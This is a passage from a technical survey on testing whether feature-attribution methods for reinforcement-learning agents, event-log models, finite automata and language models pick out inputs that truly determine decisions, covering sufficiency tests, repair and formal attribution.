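More recently, Zuo, Khan and colleagues trained a network, VisionMask, to draw a separate map for each possible action (*Why the Agent Made that Decision*, 2025). Training rewards a map for the chosen action if the pixels it highlights, shown alone, lead the agent to that action. The maps for other actions should lead the agent away from it, and the pixels left out should give the agent no preference. A penalty on area keeps the maps small.

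In a comparison with five other methods, including LIME, across six games and driving simulations, VisionMask had the best insertion score in every environment and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros. In the keep-only test, the agent chose its original action in 88% to 99.6% of states with VisionMask, compared with 72% to 90% with LIME. VisionMask had an advantage in this test because its training optimises almost exactly what the test measures.

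Zuo and colleagues describe LIME's masks as binary, so the pixels LIME selects keep their actual values. Whenever the agent chose a different action on the masked image, that image was a counterexample to the claim that the selected pixels were sufficient. LIME's selections were therefore insufficient in at least 10% to 28% of states, depending on the environment, with just one replacement tried for the rest of the image.

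Maps with little information can also get high keep-only scores. RISE scored 80% to 93%, but its attributions were spread almost evenly over the image, so most of the picture probably stayed visible. A fair comparison requires keeping the same number of pixels for each method. Scores also depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. VisionMask's insertion score for Super Mario Bros ranged from 52% to 68% depending on whether the replacement was black, blur, an average colour or the game's background.

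Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, and over 89% of the responses were positive. These responses measure how convincing the maps are. One of the examples is better evidence. In it, Mario moves left, away from a plant that the map highlights, but when the plant is removed from the image, the agent chooses to jump right. The plant's pixels therefore form a contrastive set.

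Even a selection that passes the keep-only test may be fragile. Jin and colleagues show a photo of a loggerhead turtle that the model classified correctly from LIME's selected regions alone. Uncovering three more regions changed the answer to "coral reef". They propose measuring how often the answer stays the same when a few randomly chosen regions are uncovered. The sampling bound above also applies to this rate.

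### Changing the game itself

Covering pixels often produces images that no game would display. To test researchers' interpretations of saliency maps, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, instead changed the game's state and rendered a new, valid image from it. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on such maps, of which 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

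Their method first turns an interpretation of a saliency map into a falsifiable claim: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which leads to a particular behaviour. They then change the relevant objects and check whether the map and the behaviour respond as they should if the claim is true. They tested this on two Atari games with three kinds of map. None was LIME or SHAP, although two also work by altering the image.

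In Breakout, the player clears bricks with a ball, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The map was bright around such a gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole brick pattern sideways. If the claim were true, the bright area should have moved with the gap. Instead, its brightness depended on the gap's position, fading when the bricks moved left and increasing when they moved right.

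In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, by resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, often because the agent died early, but the maps hardly changed. For one kind of map, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly marked the score as important to the agent, but they gave almost no indication of how much a given change would reduce its reward.

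The enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter on the saliency map as they approached, as if the agent were responding to danger. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and brightness had a correlation of −0.28 for one of the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlation for that enemy was −0.03. Something else that varied during normal play had probably produced the pattern.

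Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. Huber and colleagues object that when a claim based on a map fails a test, the failure doesn't show whether the map was wrong or a person misread it. In Breakout, for instance, the agent may respond to gaps only in certain places, which would make the map accurate and the claim about tunnels wrong. This is a fair objection to using such experiments to rank attribution methods, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a particular explanation of an agent is true.

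### From one step to the whole episode

A test at one step can miss a feature that determines an episode's outcome. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car that passes two junctions and follows the direction on the sign at each. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the destination adds 10, so the full trip earns 8. Both routes from the first junction are equally long, so the car still earns 8 if the direction there is hidden and it picks at random. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map, so hiding the direction there lowers the expected return for the rest of the trip from 9 to 4.

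A tester who tried only the first junction would conclude that the direction has no effect on the return. If the direction is missing at both junctions, and the other route has a similar second junction, the expected return for the trip falls from 8 to 3.

Testing a whole episode requires running it again after the change, because feeding altered copies of the recorded states to the policy leaves out the change's effects on later states. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses reruns to test scores that attribute a disaster in a simulation to individual actions. It deletes the 3 or 10 highest-scored actions, generates a new run and measures how far the final risk falls, with randomly scored actions as a baseline. The same approach would work for features. A tester would hide the selected readings at the selected steps, restart the simulator from the same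 state and compare both the actions and the return.

| Test | Access needed | What a pass means | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws with the top features fixed | Run the policy on chosen inputs | The action rarely changes under the chosen distribution | Treating the result as a proof of sufficiency |
| Hiding one feature for whole episodes | Policy and simulator | The score matches the feature's effect on the return | Missing features that matter only together |
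| Deletion | Run the policy on edited inputs | Removing the top features changes the output | Concluding that those features are sufficient |
| Insertion or keep-only | Run the policy on edited inputs | The top features restore the output with one kind of cover | Using the same cover as the attribution method |
| Randomising the weights | The network's weights | The scores depend on what the agent learned | Concluding that the scores are correct |
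| Changing the game state | A simulator with editable states | The claim held in the states tried | Blaming the scores for a person's misreading |

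## Attribution in event sequences and language models

A controller's state has the same number of features at every step, but a hospital record or a chatbot's answer keeps getting longer. Here the features are events, words or tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model takes in and produces), and each new one needs a score.

### Event logs

An event log records the steps of many cases of a process, such as loan applications. Companies train models on these logs to predict how an unfinished case will end. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested LIME and SHAP on such predictions, using boosted trees and three logs covering manufacturing orders, hospital patients with sepsis and loan applications.

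Boosted trees need a fixed list of features, so the events must first be encoded. Aggregate encoding counts how often each activity has occurred and summarises the numerical values, which keeps the list about the same length as the case grows. Index-based encoding gives each step its own features, so the list grows with every event. In these logs, its length ranged from 11 to 1,654 features.

Velmurugan and colleagues explained each case ten times and compared the ten top-scored features across these explanations. A stability of 1 means that all ten explanations selected the same features, and 0 means no similarity. The table shows LIME's results for two of the logs.

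| Encoding | Sepsis | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, one model for all lengths | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Aggregate, one model per length | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Index-based, one model per length | 0.33 | 0.24 |

LIME generally became less stable as the list of features grew, probably because its random copies cover a larger space more thinly. The sepsis log is a partial exception, since its lowest value comes from an aggregate encoding. SHAP scored 1.00 throughout, but the study probably used the version for tree models, which doesn't sample at random, so the score is weak evidence about KernelSHAP.

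To test whether the scores were right, they changed the top 10% of features to values outside the range given in the explanation and measured how much the predicted probability moved. The shift was low to moderate for both methods, and slightly larger for SHAP. Longer cases did not generally have worse explanations, and in the loan log they tended to have better ones. This is compatible with the sharp drop in pass rates that Bassan and colleagues found, because a shift in probability is a much weaker requirement than sufficiency, and the loan models were more accurate for longer cases.

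### Pooling older events

A recurrent neural network reads events one at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. Applying SHAP to the latest event with the hidden state held fixed attributes the whole prediction to that event. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead varies inputs across the whole sequence. It scores an event by replacing it with an average event, and a feature by replacing its value at every step. It can also score one feature of one event, such as the amount of a single transaction.

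With hundreds of events there are far too many coalitions to try, so TimeSHAP pools the older ones.

1. Split the sequence into a recent group, at first only the latest event, and an older group with all the rest.
2. Compute the Shapley values of the two groups, which takes only four coalitions.
3. Move the split back one event at a time until the older group's score is below a tolerance.
4. Treat the older group as a single feature from then on.

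Bento and colleagues tested this on a model that detects stolen bank accounts from logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In 1,000 flagged sequences, a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14. They could then compute exact values for 58% of the sequences instead of 10%. Over ten repeats, the scores' standard deviation divided by their mean fell from 1.71 to 0.98. The scores were still noisy, with a typical variation about as large as the score itself.

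The latest event accounted for only 41% of the model's score on average, so the history matters. In one sequence of 286 events, TimeSHAP pooled the oldest 277. It gave the highest score, 0.48, to a change of account settings four events before the current transaction, while the transaction scored 0.001. TimeSHAP also gave the client's age a high score, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

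Pooling can hide important events whose effects cancel out. Suppose a login from a new country raises the fraud score by 0.3 and a later identity check lowers it by 0.3. Their combined score is about zero, so TimeSHAP could pool them and the user would see neither. A low score for the older group also doesn't show that the recent events are enough to determine the decision, because a history other than the average one might still change it.

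TimeSHAP explains one prediction at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to every intermediate prediction for patients in intensive care, using the events up to that point. This gives a full set of scores for each step, but an early event can get credit again at every later step, as the switch did in the two-step example.

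Another option is to group events by their role in the process. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, start a new segment at each activity that rarely follows the one before it. They then run KernelSHAP with the segments as features. For 30-event loan applications, this gave about eight segments, so the number of coalitions fell from about a billion to 256.

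They tested the scores by replacing the top-scored 40% of each sequence with average values. For applications that the model expected to end in cancellation, this changed the output by an average of 77% with segments and 83% with single events. For expected acceptances, segments produced the larger change, 128% against 91%, but these percentages are erratic because the original outputs were close to zero. Segments therefore seem to lose little accuracy, and they made it easy to see that repeated loan offers pushed the prediction towards cancellation. In a log of municipal procedures with 283 different activities, though, the segments averaged only about two events, so grouping simplified much less.

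### An exact test on words

Unlike neural networks, finite automata allow a computer to find a minimal sufficient set quickly, even in a long sequence. An automaton reads a word one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the word. Security software uses automata to recognise malicious network traffic, and researchers sometimes represent the policies of trained agents as automata. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) treats positions in the word as the features. Positions outside a sufficient set can take any letter without changing the decision.

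Their example automaton accepts words of four kinds:

- abc followed by one or more d's
- ab, then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's
- b, then one or more c's, then da
- b followed by one or more c's

It rejects accc. Changing the first letter to b gives bccc, which it accepts, so {1} is a contrastive set. Changing the second and fourth letters gives abcd, which it also accepts, so {2, 4} is another. These are the only minimal contrastive sets, so by the hitting-set rule the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The first is sufficient because no accepted word starts with ac, and the second because no accepted word starts with a and ends with c. Freeing the positions one at a time from left to right gives {1, 4}.

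Cuartas Granada and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but this automaton is small enough for exact Shapley values to be calculated. It accepts only 27 of the 456,976 four-letter words, so the scores for rejecting accc are tiny if all 26 letters are equally likely at each position. The table gives them in thousandths.

| Position | Letter | Shapley value (thousandths) | In a minimal sufficient set? |
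|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 9.43 | yes |
| 2 | c | −2.96 | yes |
| 3 | c | −3.47 | no |
| 4 | c | −2.94 | yes |

The three c's have negative scores because each fits the accepted word bccc. The top two positions by absolute score are 1 and 3, which fail the test because abcd has the same letters at those positions. The top two by signed score are 1 and 4, which pass.

Position 1 alone isn't sufficient either, but the automaton accepts only 25 of the 17,576 four-letter words that start with "a", so 300 random draws would miss all of them 65% of the time.

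The result also depends on whether a replacement can change the word's length. The automaton rejects ceccd, and the e in second place guarantees rejection as long as each other letter is replaced by exactly one letter. If longer replacements are allowed, the e is no longer sufficient, because the automaton accepts abeeee, and {2, 3} is a minimal sufficient set instead. The same issue arises with language models, where deleting a sentence shortens the prompt.

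The time needed to find one minimal set grows at most in proportion to the size of the alphabet, the number of states and the square of the word's length. Listing all the sets is harder, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues tried it with a ten-minute limit per problem. The tests included DNA sequences of up to 2,000 letters and a network-traffic automaton with 30,590 states, which read words of up to 2,557 letters. The completed problems took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the search method, but about 1,000 problems based on paths through mazes timed out. In another group of tests, the two methods that search for minimal sufficient sets first found an average of about 52,000 of them per unfinished problem.

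These explanations cover only the final result for a word, not every decision along the way. In one maze, the last of 13 moves alone guaranteed that the path failed.

### Scoring a fixed answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The usual way to attribute an answer is to remove part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. If $P$ is the prompt, $P_{-i}$ is the prompt without part $i$, and $r_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, the effect of removing part $i$ is

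$$\Delta_i = \sum_t \bigl[\log p(r_t \mid P, r_{<t}) - \log p(r_t \mid P_{-i}, r_{<t})\bigr].$$

Here $r_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the original answer. The model only assigns probabilities to existing text.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this that closely resembles LIME. It removes random groups of sentences, records the probability of the original answer, and fits a linear model to its log-odds. The fit favours coefficients of zero for most sentences, because an answer usually depends on only a few. In one example, 32 altered prompts were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In tests on question answering and summaries with two small language models, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. In more than 95% of the attacks tested, it also gave the highest score to the malicious instruction hidden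 in the text.

*TracLLM* (2025) reports that existing attribution methods such as Shapley are slow or less accurate on long inputs, and uses a search to narrow down the relevant passages.

Keeping the answer fixed can hide how later sentences depend on the prompt. Suppose the prompt includes a sentence scheduling a meeting for Tuesday, and the model answers: "The meeting is on Tuesday. The report is due the day before, on Monday." Removing that sentence from the prompt might lower the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 2.2 in log-probability. But "Monday" would remain just as likely, because the fixed answer still contains "Tuesday". Attributing the answer's second sentence to the prompt would therefore give the meeting date a score near zero, even though the deadline depends on that date.

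*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises earlier methods for this omission. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of how prompt tokens and generated tokens influence later ones, then follows the influence back to the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly argues that, for models that reason over images, tracing back only a few steps gives too much credit to intermediate reasoning and too little to the image it came from.

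Newer methods often use the model's internal calculations instead of altered prompts. *DeltaTrace* (2026) works backwards through the network to score the evidence for the reasoning and the answer together. On a 9-billion-parameter model, it beat an earlier method of this kind, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

### Reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and attribution methods can score those steps too. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the question and the model's output into units such as sentences. Its method, AttriCoT, removes each unit once and measures the change in average log-probability per token for every later unit. A linear fit then gives a score for each pair of units. With 5 units in the question and 45 in the output, this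 takes 50 passes through the model, plus one for the original text.

They compared AttriCoT with other methods by removing up to 20% of the earlier units, highest scores first, and measuring the drop in log-probability. They used four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Among methods with a similar number of model calls, the basic version of AttriCoT produced the largest drop in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics, its lead over the next best method ranged from 3% to 19%. Asking language models to rank the units did much worse.

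This comparison favours AttriCoT because the test measures almost the same thing as the method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that removing parts one at a time is bound to be best at finding the single part whose removal matters most. The test also leaves all later text in place, so if step 3 calculates a number and step 5 repeats it, removing step 3 may barely affect step 8.

### Letting the model write again

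The alternative is to remove part of the input and let the model generate its answer again. If the meeting date is missing, the model might write that the date is unknown, and the Monday deadline would disappear too. This shows what the model would have done with the changed input, whereas the fixed-answer method shows how well the existing answer fits it.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the importance of a sentence in a model's reasoning by regenerating the text from that sentence onwards many times and comparing the distribution of final answers with the original distribution. The replacement sentence often means the same as the original, because the text before it leaves few alternatives. A second measure therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning.

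Even then, the removed idea may come back later in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) counts how many removals it takes before the idea stops reappearing, and proposes measuring importance only in versions where it never reappears. The two sensors in the two-step example are redundant in the same way.

Regeneration can also provide evidence about sufficiency. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the top-scored sentences of a text and had the model answer the question again. On two question-answering datasets, the answers became more accurate on average, so some answers must have changed. Unless random variation in the model's output caused a change, the kept sentences were not sufficient for the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement with the original answers, so the number of such failures is unknown.

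### Tool-using agents

Agents built on language models search the web, call software tools and react to the results. Researchers have applied Shapley values to the parts of these systems. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates how much each available tool contributes to an agent's response. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores the steps in a written set of instructions for an agent. Each combination of tools or steps needs a new run of the agent, so the number of runs rises quickly. Ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each one five times would take 5,120 runs.

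*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that SHAP doesn't suit systems whose components depend on each other, because most coalitions (combinations of components) are undefined or certain to fail. For instance, an agent that can plan but can't use tools may never complete a task. This objection is strongest for essential components and weaker for the sentences in a prompt, since a model can usually respond when one is missing.

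*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with a review of the agent's full record. A language model checked the records of 50 airline customer-service tasks for six kinds of error. Losing track of the task's current state was the error most clearly associated with failure, occurring in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six error labels and applied SHAP to it. Failing to follow the user's intent ranked first, closely followed by losing track of the state. These scores explain the regression's predictions, not the agent's actions. They conclude that attribution methods can't reliably locate failures in an agent's run, but they didn't test this by attributing individual actions to the agent's inputs.

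### Does attribution get worse with length?

None of these studies of language models and agents reports a formal pass rate for any length. The closest results concern the position of a step within an output.

Wei and colleagues measured how strongly the question influences each part of a model's output, relative to the model's earlier reasoning. The question's relative influence started high, fell, and peaked again 50% to 80% of the way through. They suggest that the model goes back to the question to check its answer. These changes in the scores don't show whether the scores become less accurate.

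*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupts one reasoning step, deletes all the steps after it, and tests whether the model's answer changes. Repeating this at different positions shows where a step has the most influence on the answer. The experiment tests how much the model relies on its written reasoning, but it doesn't test whether an attribution selected the right steps.

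A tester could also sample whole runs here. The tester would keep the top-scored parts of the prompt, replace the rest with other plausible text, rerun the agent with randomness turned off, and check whether any action changes. Repeating this for tasks of different lengths, with randomly chosen parts as a baseline, would show how the failure rate depends on the number of steps.

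## What to report when an attribution fails

When an attribution fails the test, the user has a ranking whose top features don't determine the decision, and a counterexample that proves it. Publishing the counterexample next to the scores takes no extra work, since the verifier or the random search has already found it. But the counterexample doesn't show which features do determine the decision. Finding them takes more computation, more access to the system, or both.

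### Repairing the set

In their 2019 audit, Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired the LIME and Anchor explanations that failed. They used the standard search for a minimal sufficient set, which tries to free features one at a time, with one verifier query each. To keep as much of the original explanation as possible, they tried to free its features last, when few others remained to replace them. This doesn't guarantee the smallest change. In the pit viper example, the repair kept two of Anchor's four features (no milk and no fins) and added four others.

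As in the incremental search, which minimal set the repair finds depends on the order. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) describes a small boosted-tree model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, it predicts an income of $50,000 or less. The two minimal sufficient sets are education with hours and education with marital status. The first is sufficient by a narrow margin, because with education and hours fixed, the trees' outputs add up to at most −0.001, and a positive sum would change the prediction.

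Suppose an attribution's top two features are relationship and hours. They aren't sufficient, because every sufficient set includes education. The repair has to keep education, but it can free marital status while hours is still fixed. It later frees relationship and keeps hours, so it returns education and hours. A procedure that freed hours before marital status would return education and marital status, which is equally correct but shares no features with the original explanation.

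With a full ranking, the tester can instead add features from the top until the set is sufficient, then try dropping each one, starting with the lowest-ranked. This gives the same set as freeing all the features in order from the lowest-ranked, usually with fewer queries. Suppose a binary search finds that the smallest sufficient set of top-ranked features has six. The sixth has to stay because the top five were not sufficient, so the tester needs only five more queries, one for each of the other features.

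In the two-step example, the ranking first passes with four elements. Dropping the unneeded ones leaves either the smallest sufficient set, $x_1$ and $x_2$ at step 1, or a set of three, depending on which of the two tied sensors the tester added.

The table compares repair with a search for a smallest set in the 2019 audit. The sizes are averages for Anchor's explanations, including a few that passed but contained unneeded features. Ignatiev and colleagues refined those by running the dropping step on each explanation's own features, which took 0.07 to 1.89 seconds on average.

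| Dataset | Size after repair | Size of a smallest set | Repair time (s) | Time for a smallest set (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| Lending | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Recidivism | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| Compas | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| German | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

Repair is good enough for most of these models. On the German credit data, it returned nine features on average when about six would have been sufficient, but finding a smallest set took nearly eight times as long as repair.

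Repairing the feature set doesn't validate the original scores, so the report shouldn't print them beside the repaired set as if the verifier had confirmed them. It should also state how many of the originally selected features remain after the repair.

### Formal feature attribution

Some users need scores for all the features. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey define the formal feature attribution of feature $i$ as the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it:

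$$\text{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|},$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the collection of all minimal sufficient sets for the decision. In the income example, education scores 1, hours and marital status score 1/2 each, and everything else scores 0. LIME and SHAP both gave relationship a non-zero score and missed that education mattered most.

A weighted version divides each set's credit equally among its members, so a feature gets more credit for belonging to a smaller set. The table shows both versions for the two-step run, whose minimal sufficient sets are {$x_1$ at 1, $x_2$ at 1} and {$x_1$ at 1, $x_3$ at 1, $x_3$ at 2}.

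| Element | Shapley value | Share of minimal sets | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ at 1 | 11/24 | 1 | 5/12 |
| $x_2$ at 1 | 2/24 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| $x_3$ at 1 | 2/24 | 1/2 | 2/12 |
| $x_1$ at 2 | 10/24 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ at 2 | −2/24 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ at 2 | 7/24 | 1/2 | 2/12 |

The switch at step 2, which had the second-highest Shapley value, now scores zero. The top two by weighted share form the smallest sufficient set.

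That isn't guaranteed. The earlier policy chooses GO if A and B are both 1, or if C is 1 and at least one of D and E is 1. C belongs to two of the three minimal sets and the other features to one each, so the top two could be C and A, which together don't guarantee GO. Weighting by set size doesn't help, because all three sets have two members. Yu and colleagues found the weighted and unweighted versions almost identical after rescaling.

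Calculating exact scores requires every minimal sufficient set, and there can be a great many. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) argue in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that calculating the scores from a list of the contrastive sets is also hard, even if every contrastive set is a pair.

A short argument shows why. Suppose the pairs give rise to $N$ minimal sufficient sets, and add a new feature that forms a contrastive pair with each of the old ones. Each of the $N$ old sets becomes a minimal sufficient set once it includes the new feature. The only other one consists of all the old features. The new feature's score is therefore $N/(N+1)$, which reveals $N$, and experts believe that no fast general method can count such sets. (The published proof uses a different construction, which miscounts for a chain of three features, but the conclusion holds.)

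In practice, one can stop early and use the sets found so far. The search works as follows.

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every sufficient set found so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether changing only those features can change the decision.
3. If it can, record them as a contrastive set. If it can't, the remaining features are sufficient, so reduce them to a minimal set and record that.
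4. Repeat until time runs out or no new proposal exists, then compute the shares from the recorded sufficient sets.

Every new sufficient set lacks at least one feature from each earlier one, so the first ones found are varied and the shares quickly become useful. Later, the search finds mostly contrastive sets. Yu, Farr and colleagues therefore switch to proposing sufficient sets directly once the contrastive sets are much smaller than the sufficient ones or have stopped changing in size. On 75 small images and short texts, computing exact scores took 58 minutes on average with the switch and 5.4 hours without it. Proposing sufficient sets from the start took 54 minutes but gave worse estimates early on.

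A positive partial score proves that the feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, but a zero may only mean that the search hasn't yet found a set that contains the feature. The recorded sets are not a random sample, so the shares don't come with a margin of error. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the shares converge quickly in general.

On 100-pixel images of handwritten 1s and 3s, the partial scores after 10 seconds differed from the exact scores by a total of 5.7, compared with 10.1 for SHAP and 11.5 for LIME. But their ranking was hardly closer to the exact ranking than SHAP's, with a rank correlation of 0.49 against 0.48. After 20 minutes, their rank correlation reached 0.80.

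On 11 tabular datasets, LIME's average rank correlation with the exact formal scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.22, and SHAP's from −0.39 to 0.27, where zero means no relationship. These figures show that LIME and SHAP measure something different from formal attribution, but that is a fault only if formal attribution is the right standard.

These correlations are also weak evidence about the top features. LIME's correlation was lowest on the lending data. In the 2019 audit, which used a different boosted-tree model, LIME passed the sufficiency test for 76% of decisions on the same data. The correlation covers the order of all nine features, whereas the sufficiency test on this data often depended on just one.

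### Contrasts that the agent can reach

A user may care more about what would have changed an action than about what fixed it. A counterexample shows such a change, but it may describe a state that the agent could never enter. The whole-run test avoids this if the transition relation is accurate. In the two-step example, the test shows that the policy could have stopped at step 2 if $x_2$ had been 0 at the start.

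This contrast is about the past. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) look instead for a future state that the agent can reach from its current one and in which it would take a requested action. Earlier methods mostly looked for the smallest change in features, but two states can have almost identical features and still be many moves apart, for example when a wall separates them.

RACCER searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state to the contrast. It scores each sequence on three measures, each from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

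- $R$ is the length of the sequence.
- $F$ is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose these actions. An agent might go to the door if it had the red key, but that explanation is misleading if the agent always picks up the blue one.
- $S$ is the share of simulations in which the agent does not choose the requested action at the end of the sequence. Chance events along the way can spoil a contrast.

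The search minimises $\alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$, with equal weights in the experiments. It grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, expands the promising branches, and keeps only states in which the agent takes the requested action. The user needs a simulator and the agent's estimates of how good each action is, but no verifier. Each search ran for 300 rounds, with 10 simulations to estimate $S$ for each new state.

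Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to turn a state into a similar one with a different action. In a 5-by-5 grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon, only 58% of the states GANterfactual-RL produced led to the requested action, and 24% broke the rules of the game. In a second task, on a slippery frozen lake, 46% led to the requested action. All of RACCER's states were possible and led to the requested action, but RACCER discards any that fail either test, and GANterfactual-RL was designed for images.

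RACCER found no contrast in about 25% of the dragon cases and 19% of the lake cases. In many of those cases, no contrast existed, because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. With the cases where none existed excluded, RACCER missed 8.6% of the dragon cases and 1.25% of the lake cases.

In a user study, 121 people saw contrasts from either RACCER or a baseline method for 10 states per agent, then predicted the agent's action in 10 new states. The RACCER group was right 76% of the time and the baseline group 71%, a statistically significant difference. When asked which of two agents was cheaper or faster, the RACCER group chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the baseline group and 50% for guessing. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helped.

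A contrast proves only that the agent would act differently in one particular state. The changed features may not have been the only reason for the original action, or the most important one.

### Responsibility scores

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply a formal definition of cause to agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a model of the possible states, actions, outcomes and rewards. A feature is a cause of an action if changing it, possibly along with a set $W$ of other features, leads to a different action. Making some or all of the changes in $W$ without changing the feature must leave the action as it was. The feature's responsibility is then

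$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}.$$

In state (1,1,1) of the two-step example, turning off the switch $x_1$ is enough to stop the robot, so $x_1$ has a responsibility of 1. Changing the sensor $x_2$ only matters if $x_3$ changes too, so $x_2$ has a responsibility of 1/2. In the alarm example, each sensor has a responsibility of 1 and the irrelevant mute switch has 0. If every feature has two values, the features with positive responsibility are exactly those that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set.

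The MeanRESP algorithm averages over many choices of $W$ and many replacement values. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a reason for averaging in a similar score for classifiers: each of two features may be able to change the output on its own, but one may do so with fewer of its values.

Sampling makes MeanRESP practical for larger problems. A positive sampled score always comes from a real cause, but sampling can miss causes with low responsibility scores. Nashed and colleagues derive a bound under which 300 samples miss a cause with a score of 0.01 at most about 5% of the time.

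They show that responsibility is close to a Shapley value in which each change in output counts less the more features have changed. They also state that a feature's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility, but this is false for negative scores. In state (1,0,1), for example, the sensor $x_2$ has a Shapley value of −2/24, which is lower than its responsibility of 0.

In four simulated tasks, the average correlation between responsibility and Shapley scores was 0.41 to 0.68. With an older definition of cause, which skips the check on partial changes in $W$, it was 0.60 to 0.88. In a highway driving task, responsibility and Shapley scores differed on about 1.4 of the top seven features. The choice of definition can matter just as much. In a taxi task, the correlation between the two versions of responsibility was only 0.39. None of these comparisons shows which ranking is right,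 and the top features can each have positive responsibility without being sufficient together.

The causal approach can also explain an action by the planner's rewards and transition probabilities, which LIME and SHAP can't do from the state features alone. In one example, a robot could head for several goals or stop for repairs. When a repair subtracted 1 point, the rewards at two goals were causes of the robot's next move. When a repair added 2 points, only one of them was, because the robot planned to collect repair rewards repeatedly instead of finishing. The explanation revealed a badly designed reward. Explaining actions this way requires an explicit planning model, which a trained neural network doesn't provide.

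Nashed and colleagues ran two studies with about 200 people each, using clips of simulated highway driving. In the first, people ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre, four from the causal method and three from simpler methods. They preferred the causal explanation whenever both kinds used the same type of information. But they ranked a simple explanation based on the state above causal ones based on rewards or transition probabilities, so the type of information mattered too. One simple explanation of a lane change gave only the car's current lane, while the causal one added that a collision was two seconds away and the other lane was empty.

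In the second study, some people imagined being passengers and others imagined being drivers who could take control. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that referred to future states. Neither study included LIME or SHAP, or tested whether people could predict what the car would do.

### A report for one audited run

Whichever option a tester chooses, others can interpret the result only if they know how the test worked. A complete report for the two-step example could look like this.

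| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | States (1,1,1) and (1,0,1); the policy chose GO both times |
| Quantity explained | Probability of GO, scored separately at each step |
| Attribution and removal method | Exact Shapley values; absent features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently |
| Ranking rule | One list for both steps, by signed score |
| Budget | 2, the size of the smallest sufficient set |
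| Features selected | $x_1$ at step 1, $x_1$ at step 2 |
| Inputs admitted | All eight starting states, and every later state that the transition relation allows |
| Number of steps | 2; only features from an action's own step or earlier may guarantee it |
| Result | Fail at step 1; the ranking first passes with 4 elements |
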